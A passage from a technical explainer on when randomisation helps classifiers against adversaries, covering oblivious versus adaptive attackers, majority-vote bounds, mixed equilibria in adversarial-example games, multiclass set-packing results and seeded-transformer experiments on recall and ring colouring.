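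More seeds also make training slower. Von Oswald and colleagues estimate that memory use and running time grow roughly in proportion to m.

### When the attacker sees the seed first

Everything so far assumes an oblivious adversary. If the attacker sees the seed before choosing an input, the objective becomes the mean over seeds of the maximum loss over inputs, and randomness no longer helps, as happened with the memory. Each seed gives a deterministic model with a worst-case loss of at least V, so the mean of these losses is also at least V.

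In the example with four inputs, an attacker who knows the seed submits input 4 when the coin has picked the generalist and input 1 when it has picked the specialist, so the loss is 1 instead of 0.5. If the attacker learns the seed with probability s and otherwise chooses without knowing it, the expected loss is 0.5 + s/2.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026), which develops a logic for proving such programs correct, illustrates the difference with a cache that holds one of two memory pages. After each miss, a coin toss decides which page stays. An adversary who sees the toss can request the other page and force a miss in every round, while an oblivious adversary gets n misses in n rounds with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

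The same condition appears in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), where an algorithm receives strings from an unknown language in an order chosen by an adversary, and must produce further strings that cover as much of the language as possible. The paper measures success by lower density, roughly the share of the language that the algorithm is sure to cover in the long run. If the adversary fixes the order in advance, a randomised algorithm achieves an expected lower density of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, which is better than any deterministic algorithm can guarantee. The paper proves that no randomised algorithm can guarantee more. Randomisation gives no advantage if the adversary can react to each random choice.

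The order of the mean and the maximum also matters during training. At each step, many defences search for an altered input that fools the current network, then train the network on it. If the network contains noise, and the attack and the training step use the same draw of it, training reduces the mean of the maximum, which does not reward varied behaviour. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as a crucial difference between their objective and earlier randomised defences, because theirs weights each input by its mean loss over several seeds. Noise may still help the earlier methods, for example by preventing overfitting, but the worst-case argument does not explain such a benefit.

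### Majority voting

If a model is right on most seeds, running it on t independent seeds and returning the most frequent answer can make it more reliable. This works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

To see how many votes this takes, fix an input. Let Δ be the probability of the most likely right answer, y, minus the probability of the most likely wrong one, and suppose Δ is positive. Pick any wrong answer z. Score each vote +1 if it is y, −1 if it is z and 0 otherwise. The scores have a mean of at least Δ, and z can only win if their total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can fall below its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−tΔ²/2). With W possible wrong answers, the chance that any of them wins is at most

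W · exp(−tΔ²/2),

and this is at most δ if

t ≥ (2/Δ²) · ln(W/δ).

Proposition 2 in the paper by von Oswald and colleagues has the same form, but with δ/W inside the logarithm. That fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and a single vote would satisfy the bound for any δ. The fraction appears to be inverted by mistake.

If there are two possible answers and the model is right 60 percent of the time, then Δ = 0.2, and 231 votes are enough to bring the error below 1 percent. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, 15 votes are enough. The bound is conservative, since a normal approximation gives about 130 votes for the 60 percent case.

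Voting lowers accuracy on an input when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model is right on some input 40 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of 11 votes is right only about 25 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 2 percent. With 101 votes the input fails almost every time, which the seed was meant to prevent. Average accuracy may still rise if most other inputs have a positive Δ, so a good average after voting can hide inputs that an attacker could reuse.

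The right answer can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. Suppose a memory has room for 5 of 20 items, and each item is five bits long, giving 32 possible values. If the model guesses at random whenever it has lost an item, the right value gets about 27 percent of the votes and each wrong value about 2 percent, so voting over around 260 runs recovers every item. If it instead returns five zeros for every lost item, that answer gets 75 percent of the votes, and voting loses nearly everything. The two models store the same items and have almost the same accuracy on a single run, but voting works better for the first because its errors are spread over many different values.

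If the worst-case loss is low enough, the right answer is guaranteed a majority on every input, because each input fails on less than half of the seeds. But even the lowest achievable worst-case loss may be too high for this, as it is for a memory that can hold fewer than half of its items.

### A vote over fixed seeds

So far, each vote has used fresh seeds. If a designer instead draws t seeds once and reuses them for every prediction, the vote is a deterministic model, and an attacker may know all of its seeds.

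Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove that such a model can keep most of the protection. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a randomised classifier and an attacker who may replace each input with any of finitely many altered versions. For each example, take the altered version that fails on the largest share of seeds. If that share is at least ½ − η, for a chosen margin η between 0 and ½, count the example as weak. Let b be the proportion of weak examples, K the number of altered versions of each example, and δ a small tolerance. The theorem sets

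t = (100/η²) · log(K/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the one-off draw of seeds, the attacker can then defeat the fixed vote on at most a proportion b + δ of examples.

The proof starts with one altered version of an example that is not weak. Each seed gets it wrong with probability below ½ − η, so the chance that at least half of the t seeds do is at most exp(−2η²t). Summing over all K versions gives a bound of K · exp(−2η²t), which the choice of t keeps below δ². So the chance that the vote gets at least one altered version of such an example wrong is at most δ². By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than a proportion δ of these examples are vulnerable is at most δ. The weak examples account for the remaining b.

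A single frozen seed offers no such protection. With enough seeds in the vote, an attacker can't find a successful alteration for most examples, because no allowed alteration fools half of the seeds at once. The theorem gives no guarantee for the generalist and specialist, because every input there fails half the time, so each example would count as weak.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. They started from a defence by Dong and Xu that randomly changes some of the network's filters for every prediction. Under one common attack, a vote of 11 models with fixed filters classified 63.0 percent of images correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence. The fixed filters also did better by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points under three other conditions, including unaltered images.

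This is weak evidence for the theorem, because Ahmadi and colleagues trained each of the 11 models separately on its own fixed filters, whereas the theorem is about fixing the seeds of a single trained model. The gain may come from combining separately trained networks. Both systems also scored higher against AutoAttack than against the simpler attack. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is normally the harder test, so these scores suggest that it did not find the most damaging alterations.

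A majority vote can require far more votes with fixed seeds than with fresh ones. With fresh seeds, the required number depends on the margin η and the tolerated error δ, but not on how many inputs the attacker can choose from. If the classifier is right on at least 60 percent of seeds (η = 0.1) and δ = 0.01, about 230 votes keep the error on any given input below 1 percent. A fixed set of seeds has to work for all K alterations the attacker can choose from at once. On CIFAR-10, each image has 3,072 colour values, and a typical attack may shift each by up to 8 steps in either direction, so K can be as large as 17 to the power 3,072. The proof then requires about 436,000 votes, and the theorem's loose constant of 100 raises that to about 87 million.

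These figures are upper bounds, and far fewer fixed seeds may be enough in practice. An attacker also gains nothing by resubmitting an input to a fixed vote. When an oblivious adversary has only one try, randomness can greatly reduce the computation per prediction, although a large enough deterministic model could do without randomness.

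## When mixing classifiers beats every single classifier

Proposition 1 compares a randomised model with the deterministic models that the same network can represent, so the randomised model's advantage might disappear in a larger network. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail, shows that this happens when there are only two classes and the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. A large enough set of deterministic classifiers then always contains one that does at least as well as any given randomised classifier. With three or more classes, there may be no such deterministic classifier, even among all possible functions.

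### The game

Each example consists of an input x and its correct label y. The defender chooses a classifier h. The attacker knows h and may replace x with any x′ within a distance ε of it. The adversarial risk of h is the share of examples on which the attacker can cause an error:

R(h) = E[ max over x′ of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A randomised ensemble draws a classifier h from a distribution μ for every prediction. Its adversarial risk is

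R(μ) = E[ max over x′ of P(h(x′) ≠ y) ],

with the probability taken over the draw of h. The attacker chooses x′ before the draw, so he is an oblivious adversary.

This risk is the worst case over each example's alterations, averaged over examples. One example that always fails therefore counts the same as two that each fail half the time.

### Two classifiers that fail in different places

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half of the points lie at 0 and are labelled "minus". A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labelled "plus". The attacker can move each point by up to 1.

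Classifier f₁ labels points to the left of −½ "plus" and all others "minus". Classifier f₂ is its mirror image and labels only points to the right of ½ "plus". f₁ already misclassifies the examples at 1, and the attacker makes it misclassify the rest by moving those at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. The mirrored attack makes f₂ misclassify every example too.

If a fair coin picks the classifier, the attacker has to choose a direction for the examples at 0. Moving them left fools only f₁ and moving them right fools only f₂, so either move works half the time. The attack still always succeeds on the outer examples, and the adversarial risk drops from 1 to ¾.

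Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this observation into an exact formula. For each example, they take the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool with some alteration, and subtract the largest share that he can fool with a single one. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game. Their Theorem 3.2 is

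R(μ) = (mean of R(h) over the classifiers in μ) − (mean gap over the examples).

On the line, the gap is ½ for the examples at 0 and zero for the others, so the mean gap is ¼ and the formula gives 1 − ¼ = ¾. A mixture beats the best single classifier in the set exactly when the mean gap is larger than the difference between the mean risk and the best risk. The formula evaluates a given mixture but doesn't guarantee that a good one exists or show how to find one.

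The gain from mixing varies widely. In one of the paper's examples, with four points in a plane, no straight boundary has an adversarial risk below ⅓, but an even mixture of two such boundaries has a risk of ¼. In a more extreme case, there is a single data point, and each classifier's straight boundary just touches the region the attacker can reach, at a different place. Any one of these classifiers is certain to fail, but an even mixture of all of them has a risk of zero. Mixing classifiers with parallel boundaries gains nothing, because the alteration that fools the most robust classifier the attacker can fool also fools every less robust one.

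### An attacker who pays for each change

The gap formula compares a mixture only with the classifiers it contains. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that, with two classes, a mixture can beat every classifier that is the sign of a continuous function. The result depends on the attacker being penalised for changing examples. The attacker's payoff is the adversarial risk minus λ times a penalty, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is either the share of examples altered or the average distance the attacker moves them.

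Without the penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. Suppose the two classes form bell curves on a line. The attacker pushes every example as far as he can towards the other class, and the best boundary stays midway between the curves.

With the penalty, the attacker moves only the examples that he can get across the boundary. The strip next to the boundary then contains no examples of the class that belongs there, so the defender does better by giving the strip the other label. After that change, the old attack is no longer the best one. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are each the best reply to the other.

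In Theorem 2, the mixture combines any deterministic classifier h₁ with a second classifier h₂, which is the best reply to the best attack on h₁. It uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. If α is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised risk than h₁. Building this mixture requires the exact best attack and the exact best reply, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. Pinot and colleagues trained an approximate version, called boosted adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack dropped sharply in later tests reported in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*.

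The limits on α show what the penalty does. Suppose the attacker pays λ for each example he alters, and consider two kinds of example that h₁ classifies correctly:

- **Inside the strip.** Against h₁, the attacker gains 1 − λ here. No single alteration fools both h₁ and h₂, so against the mixture he gets α − λ by fooling h₁, or 1 − α by leaving the example alone, since h₂ is already wrong about it. Both amounts are below 1 − λ.
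- **Just beyond the strip.** These examples were safe under h₁, but moving one into the strip now fools h₂. That works with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attack costs more than it gains.

The mixture creates new weaknesses, but the attacker cannot profitably exploit them. When the penalty λ is small, the mixture lowers the attacker's payoff on an example inside the strip by 1 − α, which is less than λ. At λ = 0.01, the guaranteed improvement is therefore under one percentage point per example, and it shrinks to zero as λ does.

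An attacker who faces no penalty would also exploit the new weaknesses, and the result would depend on how many examples lie in each region. With the two bell curves and a small ε, each class is denser just beyond the strip than inside it, so the mixture exposes more examples than it protects. In an illustration by Pinot and colleagues, however, the mixture reduces the expected number of successful attacks from 8 to 6.5, because attacks on six points now succeed only half the time and three other points become vulnerable half the time.

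### Equilibria without a penalty

Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They prove (Theorem 1) that it then makes no difference which side commits first. The lowest risk the defender can guarantee with a mixture equals the highest risk the attacker can force with a randomised attack chosen before seeing the classifier. This is the equality form of Yao's principle for the adversarial game, and it holds for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition.

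So for every δ > 0 there is an approximate equilibrium, in which the defender's mixture is within δ of the best possible. If the defender chooses from a finite set of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. In the example on the line, with only f₁ and f₂ available, the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them, and the attacker tosses another to decide which way to move the examples at 0. Neither can then improve on ¾ by changing only their own strategy.

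This theorem proves that an equilibrium mixture exists. It doesn't guarantee that mixing helps, because in some games the equilibrium mixture puts all its weight on one classifier.

The paper also gives an algorithm to find the best weights for L fixed classifiers. Each step finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures how each classifier does against it, and moves weight away from those that do badly. If the attacks are exact and each error costs 1, the best mixture found in T steps is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum. For ten classifiers, the bound is about 0.03 after 40,000 steps. However, finding an exact attack is usually NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A second version of the algorithm avoids this by sampling possible alterations and replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation.

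Meunier and colleagues tested the first version on ten random linear classifiers in a plane, with one class around the origin and the other split into two clusters, one on each side. The mixture did better than the best of the ten once the attacker could move points by more than 2. The guarantee covers only the choice of weights for a fixed set of classifiers.

### With two classes, a threshold does as well

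Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised classifier with two classes, there is a deterministic classifier that is at least as good. Call the classes 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers 1 on input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers 1 if p(x) > t and 0 otherwise. They show that for at least one threshold, or in the limit of a sequence of thresholds, this classifier's adversarial risk is no higher than the randomised classifier's (Theorem 4.1).

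The proof considers one example at a time. For an example with label 0, suppose m is the highest value of p that the attacker can reach. The attacker can then make the randomised classifier fail with probability m. The classifier with threshold t fails if the attacker can reach a point where p is above t, which is possible whenever t is below m. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this also happens with probability m. The same argument works for label 1, with the lowest value of p in place of the highest. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same risk as the randomised one (or, in some unusual cases, a lower one), so the best of them has a risk no higher than that of the randomised classifier.

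This is the argument for freezing the best seed, with the threshold t as the seed. An attacker who learns the seed can normally exploit it, but here he gains nothing because the same alteration is best at every threshold. For an example with label 0, he always moves to the point where p is highest.

On the line, the even mixture of f₁ and f₂ answers "plus" with probability ½ beyond ±½ and with probability 0 in between. Any threshold below ½ gives a classifier that answers "plus" in both outer regions, and the attacker fools it on every example, so its risk is 1. A threshold of ½ or more gives a classifier that always answers "minus". It is right about every example at 0 and wrong about the others, so its risk is ½. Averaged evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1, the risk is ¾, the same as the mixture's. The constant classifier therefore has a lower risk than the mixture, and mixing f₁ and f₂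 helped only because that classifier was not available.

The set of deterministic classifiers has to be large enough to include the thresholded ones:

- **Randomised ensembles.** Thresholding gives a weighted vote. With three equally likely classifiers, the candidates answer 1 if at least one, at least two or all three of them do. An ensemble of M classifiers has at most 2^M different thresholds, or M if the weights are equal.
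- **Noise added to the input.** Thresholding gives a form of randomised smoothing. With two classes, ordinary smoothing answers 1 if the classifier does so on more than half of the noisy copies, whereas the theorem may require a different cut-off.

These alternatives need more computation. A weighted vote runs all M networks for each prediction, whereas a randomised ensemble runs only one. Smoothing needs many noisy runs to estimate p(x). The theorem also does not specify which threshold to use. There may be few candidates, but comparing them requires computing the adversarial risk of each, which is hard to do exactly.

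The theorem is consistent with the gains from mixing described earlier. Mixing can help classifiers with straight boundaries because a vote among them may have a bent boundary, which no classifier in the original set has. Randomised ensembles bring no benefit if the set is closed under unions and intersections, meaning that joining or overlapping the regions where two classifiers answer 1 always gives the region where another classifier in the set answers 1. The set of all measurable functions has this property, but the set of networks of a fixed size generally does not.

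The argument fails when the attacker incurs a penalty for altering an example, which is why Pinot and colleagues' result still holds. Suppose a mixture never fails on some unaltered example, the best alteration fools it with probability 0.6, and the penalty for an alteration is 0.5. The attacker's net gain is 0.1. Altering the example fools 60 percent of the thresholded classifiers with certainty, for a net gain of 0.5 each, and the attacker leaves it unaltered for the rest. His average gain over thresholds is 0.3, so it may be that no threshold matches the mixture. He gains more against the deterministic classifiers because he can attack only when he knows he will succeed, whereas against the mixture he incurs the penalty even when the attack fails.

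The theorem also concerns risk averaged over examples, which can hide differences between them. Suppose the attacker can move two equally likely examples with different labels to the same point. A deterministic classifier gives that point a single label, so it always misclassifies at least one of the two examples. A classifier that picks between the two labels with equal probability misclassifies each example half the time. The adversarial risk is ½ in both cases, but randomizing lowers the worst example's failure rate, the quantity in Proposition 1, from 1 to ½. Randomness can therefore prevent an attacker from reliably defeating the classifier on a chosen example, even with two classes and unlimited capacity.

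### Three classes

With three classes, randomness can lower the average risk too. In one such case, three equally likely examples lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each in its own class. Any two are √2 apart, so an attacker who can move each example by up to 0.75 can bring them together at their midpoint, about 0.71 from each. He cannot bring all three together, because the point closest to all of them is about 0.82 from each.

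A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two examples that an adversary can move there. It can therefore protect at most one of the three examples, and its risk is at least ⅔. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a risk of exactly ⅔.

A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability at any point that two examples can reach, and give the right answer at any point that only one can reach. The best attack on each example then succeeds with probability ½. No randomised classifier can do better on average. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities of a right answer that a classifier guarantees on the three examples, any two of them sum to at most 1, because both examples can be moved to the same midpoint. Adding the three pairwise inequalities gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ 3, so the average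 is at most ½.

Thresholding fails here because no single number orders the three classes. Choosing the most probable class at each midpoint leads to a tie, and breaking the ties badly gives a higher risk than always predicting the same class. If ties between classes 1 and 2 go to 1, ties between 2 and 3 go to 2, and ties between 3 and 1 go to 3, every example is misclassified at one midpoint and the risk is 1.

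### Set packing

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to any finite set of examples. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move them to a common point. A deterministic classifier can protect a collection of examples only if no two of them conflict. Finding the conflict-free collection with the greatest total probability is a version of set packing, a problem in combinatorics. By Theorem 3.1, this greatest total equals 1 minus the lowest risk of any deterministic classifier.

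A randomised classifier protects each example with a probability qᵢ between 0 and 1, instead of either protecting it or not. If several examples with different labels can be perturbed to the same point, their probabilities can sum to at most 1, because the classifier gives only one answer at a time. Theorem 3.2 states that the best total under these limits gives the lowest randomised risk. Finding this optimum is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently once it has the list of conflicts. Finding the best deterministic classifier is much harder in general, because each qᵢ must be either 0 or 1.

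The table applies the two theorems to equally likely examples, each with its own class.

| Conflicts | Best deterministic risk | Best randomised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples with a common point | ½ | ½ |
| Three, each pair with a common point but not all three | ⅔ | ½ |
| Three, all with one common point | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Five in a ring, each in conflict with its two neighbours | ⅗ | ½ |
| Ten, each pair with a common point but no three | 9/10 | ½ |

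The second row agrees with the paper's construction for K classes, where the gap between the two risks is at least ½ − 1/K, or ⅙ for K = 3.

According to the paper's Theorem 4.1, randomness can help only if the conflicts contain one of two patterns. In the first, every two examples in a group conflict, but no point is common to the whole group, as in the three-class example. The second is an odd ring of five or more examples, or the complement of such a ring, in which two examples conflict exactly when they would not in the ring. If either pattern is present, some choice of probabilities for the examples makes the gap positive, though a particular dataset may still have no gap. A computer can check for the patterns efficiently, but deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

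Neither pattern can occur with two classes. Among any three examples, at least two share a label, and examples with the same label don't conflict. Neighbours in a ring must have different labels, which is impossible in an odd ring with only two labels. So in the two-class case, the theorem gives the same answer as thresholding.

The distance measure also matters. Many attacks on images limit the change to each colour value separately, so the region an attacker can reach is a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, which rules out the three-class example but not the rings. Theorem 5.1 shows that even under this limit, some datasets with enough classes and dimensions have a gap arbitrarily close to ½.

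### How much randomness can gain

A gap of nearly ½ arises only when the randomised classifier itself fails about half the time. Suppose a randomised classifier has adversarial risk R, and we replace it with a deterministic one that returns its majority answer at each point. If an attacker can fool this vote on some example, the attacker can reach a point where the randomised classifier gives the right answer with probability at most ½. The randomised classifier therefore fails on that example at least half the time. Because its average failure rate is R, this can happen on at most a share 2R of the examples, so the vote's risk is at most 2R.

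For classifiers with unlimited capacity, randomness can at best halve the adversarial risk, whatever the number of classes. If a randomised classifier has a risk of 5 percent, some deterministic classifier has a risk of 10 percent or less.

The earlier argument that a network with enough capacity has no reason to use its seed does not apply to the multiclass examples, because no deterministic classifier is best for every input. Even if the defender can use any function, inputs with different labels can be altered into the same input, and a deterministic function can give that input only one label. If inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, this conflict cannot arise, so a perfect deterministic classifier exists and the earlier argument applies.

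Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove their multiclass results only for finite collections of examples and leave continuous distributions open.

### People who adapt to the classifier

In strategic classification, the people being classified change their own data to get a favourable decision, as a loan applicant might. Unlike attackers, they are not trying to cause errors, and some of them deserve the decision they want.

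*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a learner who chooses the mixture with the lowest loss on a sample of people, who respond to the mixture as a whole. It bounds how much worse this mixture will do, on average, on new people than on the sample. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the classifiers, a measure of how easily they can fit random noise. A similar bound holds for deterministic classifiers, so this result does not show that mixing lowers the best achievable loss.

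*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) gives a case where randomness speeds up learning. Each person occupies a position in a star, which has a centre connected to Δ leaves, and can move to a neighbouring position. The correct rule accepts one leaf, but the learner doesn't know which. People at that leaf and at the centre should be accepted, and people at the other leaves should not. An opponent chooses the people one at a time and may adapt to what has happened so far.

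Any deterministic learner can be forced to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, but a randomised one can keep the expected number to at most log Δ. With 1,024 leaves and logarithms to base 2, that means at least 1,023 mistakes for the deterministic learner and an expected 10 or fewer for the randomised one. These bounds apply to learners that don't already know the right leaf. A learner that knew it could use a deterministic rule and make no mistakes, because people at the centre would move to that leaf and those at the other leaves could not reach it.

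## Experiments with transformers that are given random seeds

Training may not find a good mixture even where one exists. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on small transformers that could learn to use or ignore a random seed. In theory, a network trained on average loss gains nothing from the seed, while one trained on a q-norm loss should use it and do better on its hardest inputs. Two of their three tasks are supervised, meaning the network learns from examples with known standards of success. In one it recalls items from a list too long for its memory, and in the other it colours the points of a ring.

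### Four versions of the same network

For each task, von Oswald and colleagues trained the same architecture in four ways.

| | Average loss | q-norm loss |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | An ordinary deterministic network | A deterministic network that concentrates on its hardest inputs |
| Many seeds | A network that could randomise but gains nothing by it | A network that should randomise |

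The experimenters draw the fixed seed once, before training, and attach it to every input in training and testing. Because the seed is constant, the network is deterministic, but it is the same size as the seeded network and takes the same kind of input.

Comparing the two networks in the right-hand column isolates the effect of the seed. Both are trained to concentrate on hard inputs, so if the seeded one does better, the objective alone cannot be the reason. The left-hand column shows whether a varying seed helps when training does not reward its use. The paper's opening figure compares the seeded q-norm network with a "deterministic" one trained on average loss, so it mixes the effects of the seed and the objective. Later graphs include the fairer comparison.

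All the networks output probabilities over the possible answers. The main score is based on the most probable answer and, for the seeded networks, is the share of seeds for which that answer is correct. The fixed-seed networks are also scored on answers drawn at random from their output probabilities, and the seeded networks on a majority vote over seeds.

Von Oswald and colleagues report each score as an average over inputs and at the 95th percentile, the level that 95 percent of inputs reach or exceed. They call the second figure performance on adversarial inputs. The results, mostly shown in graphs, are averages of five training runs. They leave out the spread between runs, which they describe as negligible.

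### Recalling items from a small memory

In the recall task, the network reads a list of 8 to 20 items, each consisting of a key and a value of five random bits. It then reads a request that contains only one of the keys, and must return the matching value. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the five bits. Every token, including the request, carries the same ten-bit seed.

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier item, so it would have nothing to forget. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore used linear attention, which leaves out the step (softmax) that normalises the attention weights. Suppose a layer turns item i into a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and turns the request into a query vector u. Its answer to the request is

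(u · k₁) v₁ᵀ + … + (u · k_N) v_Nᵀ = uᵀ ( k₁v₁ᵀ + … + k_N v_Nᵀ ).

The bracketed expression on the right is a single matrix that contains everything the layer retains about the list. This matrix is the same size for 8 items as for 20.

The network has two attention layers with key vectors of five numbers each. At most five such vectors can be at right angles to one another, so a layer can store only five items without interference. The true capacity, which von Oswald and colleagues do not measure, may be higher because there are two layers and the values are only bits.

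The architecture suggests how the seed could affect what the network stores. In the first attention layer, the seed adds the same vector to every item's key, so it cannot favour one item over another except through a rescaling step. Each token then passes through a small nonlinear network, which can combine the seed with that token's key, so the second attention layer could store different items for different seeds. It is unknown whether the trained networks work this way, since the paper analyses only their outputs.

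The main runs used batches of 512 inputs, 30 seeds per input and q = 100. Training with these settings is close to training on the worst case, because the largest loss in a batch exceeds the q-norm by at most about 6 percent. An input whose loss is 10 percent below the worst has about 1/34,000 of the worst input's weight in the gradient.

At q = 1, which is ordinary training, the networks with and without a varying seed performed almost identically. The seeded network's output probabilities hardly changed with the seed. On lists of 20 items, it got each input either right on practically every seed or wrong on practically every seed, so voting across seeds does not help it.

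As q increased, the variance of the output probabilities across seeds stayed low at first and then rose steeply around q = 16. At q = 32, the network had some success on every input in the published histogram. At the 95th percentile, the q = 100 network did much better than the fixed-seed q-norm network, and majority voting made it almost perfect. The deterministic network in the opening figure had a success rate of zero at that percentile once the lists were long enough.

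"Some success on every input" is weak evidence by itself that the network has stored the requested item. If the network has lost an item, its output for each bit is close to one half, and a tiny seed-dependent shift can flip the most probable answer. Across many seeds, it would then get all five bits right about once in 32 tries. The voting result is better evidence, because a vote among pure guesses would also be right only about once in 32 times. Voting can succeed on nearly every input only if the right value comes up more often than any wrong one, so the network must retain some information about the requested item on some of its seeds.

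A vote over many seeds can recover an item even if the transformer recalls it on only a minority of them. An ideal memory that holds five of 20 items and guesses at random when it has lost the requested one is right on only about 27 percent of seeds. If the vote compares whole five-bit values, 30 seeds are enough to recover the item roughly 98 percent of the time. Voting on each bit separately would get any given bit right only about 92 percent of the time. The paper does not specify which kind of vote it used.

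Von Oswald and colleagues also varied the number of seeds per input, m, while keeping q at 100. The seeded network outperformed its fixed-seed counterpart as soon as m was slightly above 1. This agrees with the theory, in which randomness is rewarded only when each input has more than one seed.

### Colouring a ring of ten points

The colouring task has ten vertices, numbered 1 to 10 and arranged in a ring in random order. The network must give each vertex one of three colours so that no two neighbours match. An attention mask lets each vertex exchange information only with its two neighbours, once in each of the two layers. Its colour can therefore depend on only five of the ten vertices, itself and two on each side. A network with access to the whole ring could simply alternate two colours.

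Without any exchange, the network could only assign each number a fixed colour. At least four numbers would then share a colour, and the network would fail on any ring that placed two of them side by side. The best assignment gives one colour to four numbers and each of the other colours to three. A count of the arrangements shows that it colours only 4.3 percent of rings correctly.

Von Oswald and colleagues chose the depth of the network and the size of the ring so that, in their words, "there cannot be enough communication between vertices" for a valid colouring. Known results in distributed computing do not go that far. *Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy* (2014) proves that any rule for a directed ring, in which each vertex knows which neighbour comes next, needs at least

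½ log*(n) − 1

rounds of communication. Here log*(n) is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of n to get down to 1 or less. For n = 10 the sequence is 3.3, 1.7, 0.8, so log*(10) is 3 and the bound requires only one round. *Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* (2015) adds an upper bound for directed paths, which at n = 10 comes to two rounds. The same rule works on a directed ring of ten, because any six vertices in a row look just like a stretch of path.

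The transformer has two rounds, so distance alone does not make the task impossible. But its input doesn't include the direction of the ring, and each vertex must fit all the information it receives into 16 numbers, which makes the task harder. Training may also have missed a solution that the network could represent. If no setting of the weights colours every ring, randomness can beat every deterministic network of this kind. Otherwise, randomness only improved on the deterministic solutions that training found.

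The networks trained with q = 10 and ten seeds per input. For each pair of neighbours u and v, the loss adds

P(u is red) P(v is red) + P(u is blue) P(v is blue) + P(u is green) P(v is green),

the probability that they clash if each draws its colour separately. The sum over all ten pairs is an upper bound on the probability that the ring contains a clash.

With q = 1, the results resembled those for recall. All the versions performed almost equally well, and the seeded network coloured each ring correctly on every seed or on none. With larger q, its success on individual rings varied more with the seed, and it did much better than the fixed-seed network at the 95th percentile. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the seeded network was clearly better once q was above 3. Voting brought the seeded network's success rate close to 100 percent.

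Voting is harder here than in the recall task, because a ring has 1,026 valid colourings and the correct votes can split among them. If the seed only reshuffled which numbers get which colour, with no communication, every ring would be coloured validly on 4.3 percent of seeds, and an oblivious adversary could not lower that rate. But each valid colouring would be no more frequent than many invalid ones, so the vote would usually fail. The near-perfect vote therefore suggests that the trained network favoured particular valid colourings for nearly every ring.

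The paper is also unclear about the form of this vote. Its appendix defines it as returning the most frequent output, but also uses "majority voting" for rerunning an algorithm until a checker accepts the answer. A ring's colouring is easy to check if the whole ring is visible. With a checker, no vote is necessary, and if 40 percent of seeds work, it takes 2.5 runs on average to get a valid colouring.

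### Why sampling the colours did worse

The fixed-seed network outputs a probability for each colour at each vertex, and the loss trains these probabilities. Sampling colours from them is also a form of randomisation, but the q-norm version of this network with sampled colours did not match the seeded network. Von Oswald and colleagues call this result intriguing and do not explain it.

The most likely reason is that independent draws cannot coordinate the vertices' colours. Two neighbours whose colours are drawn independently are certain to differ only if no colour is possible for both, so if a vertex could be red or blue, both its neighbours must always be green. If the ring has three separate pairs of neighbours, and every vertex in them is equally likely to be red or blue, the chance that no pair matches is only 1/8. A network that gives all three colours equal probability at every vertex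 produces a valid colouring only 1.7 percent of the time. A seed can instead change the colours of neighbouring vertices together, from one complete colouring to another.

Taking a vote over many sampled colourings would do little to help the fixed-seed network. When the colour of each vertex is drawn independently, the most likely colouring gives every vertex its most likely colour, which is the network's answer without sampling. The paper uses voting only for the seeded networks, but this puts the fixed-seed ones at little disadvantage.

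Computer scientists who study distributed algorithms make a related distinction between private coins, which each processor tosses for itself, and a random string that all processors can read. *Shared Randomness Helps with Local Distributed Problems* (2024) constructs a problem on a grid in which all the vertices of a row must output the same bit. The two ends of a row are too far apart to communicate in a few rounds, so with private coins their outputs are independent. They can agree reliably only if both are almost certain to output one particular bit, and the paper shows that an algorithm with such predictable rows fails to solve the whole problem. An algorithm with private coins therefore needs on the order of √n rounds, whereas a shared string makes the problem easy. *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems* (2025) points out that this setting assumes the shared string is unknown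 to whoever selects the input, which is the same condition that protects a seeded model from an oblivious adversary.

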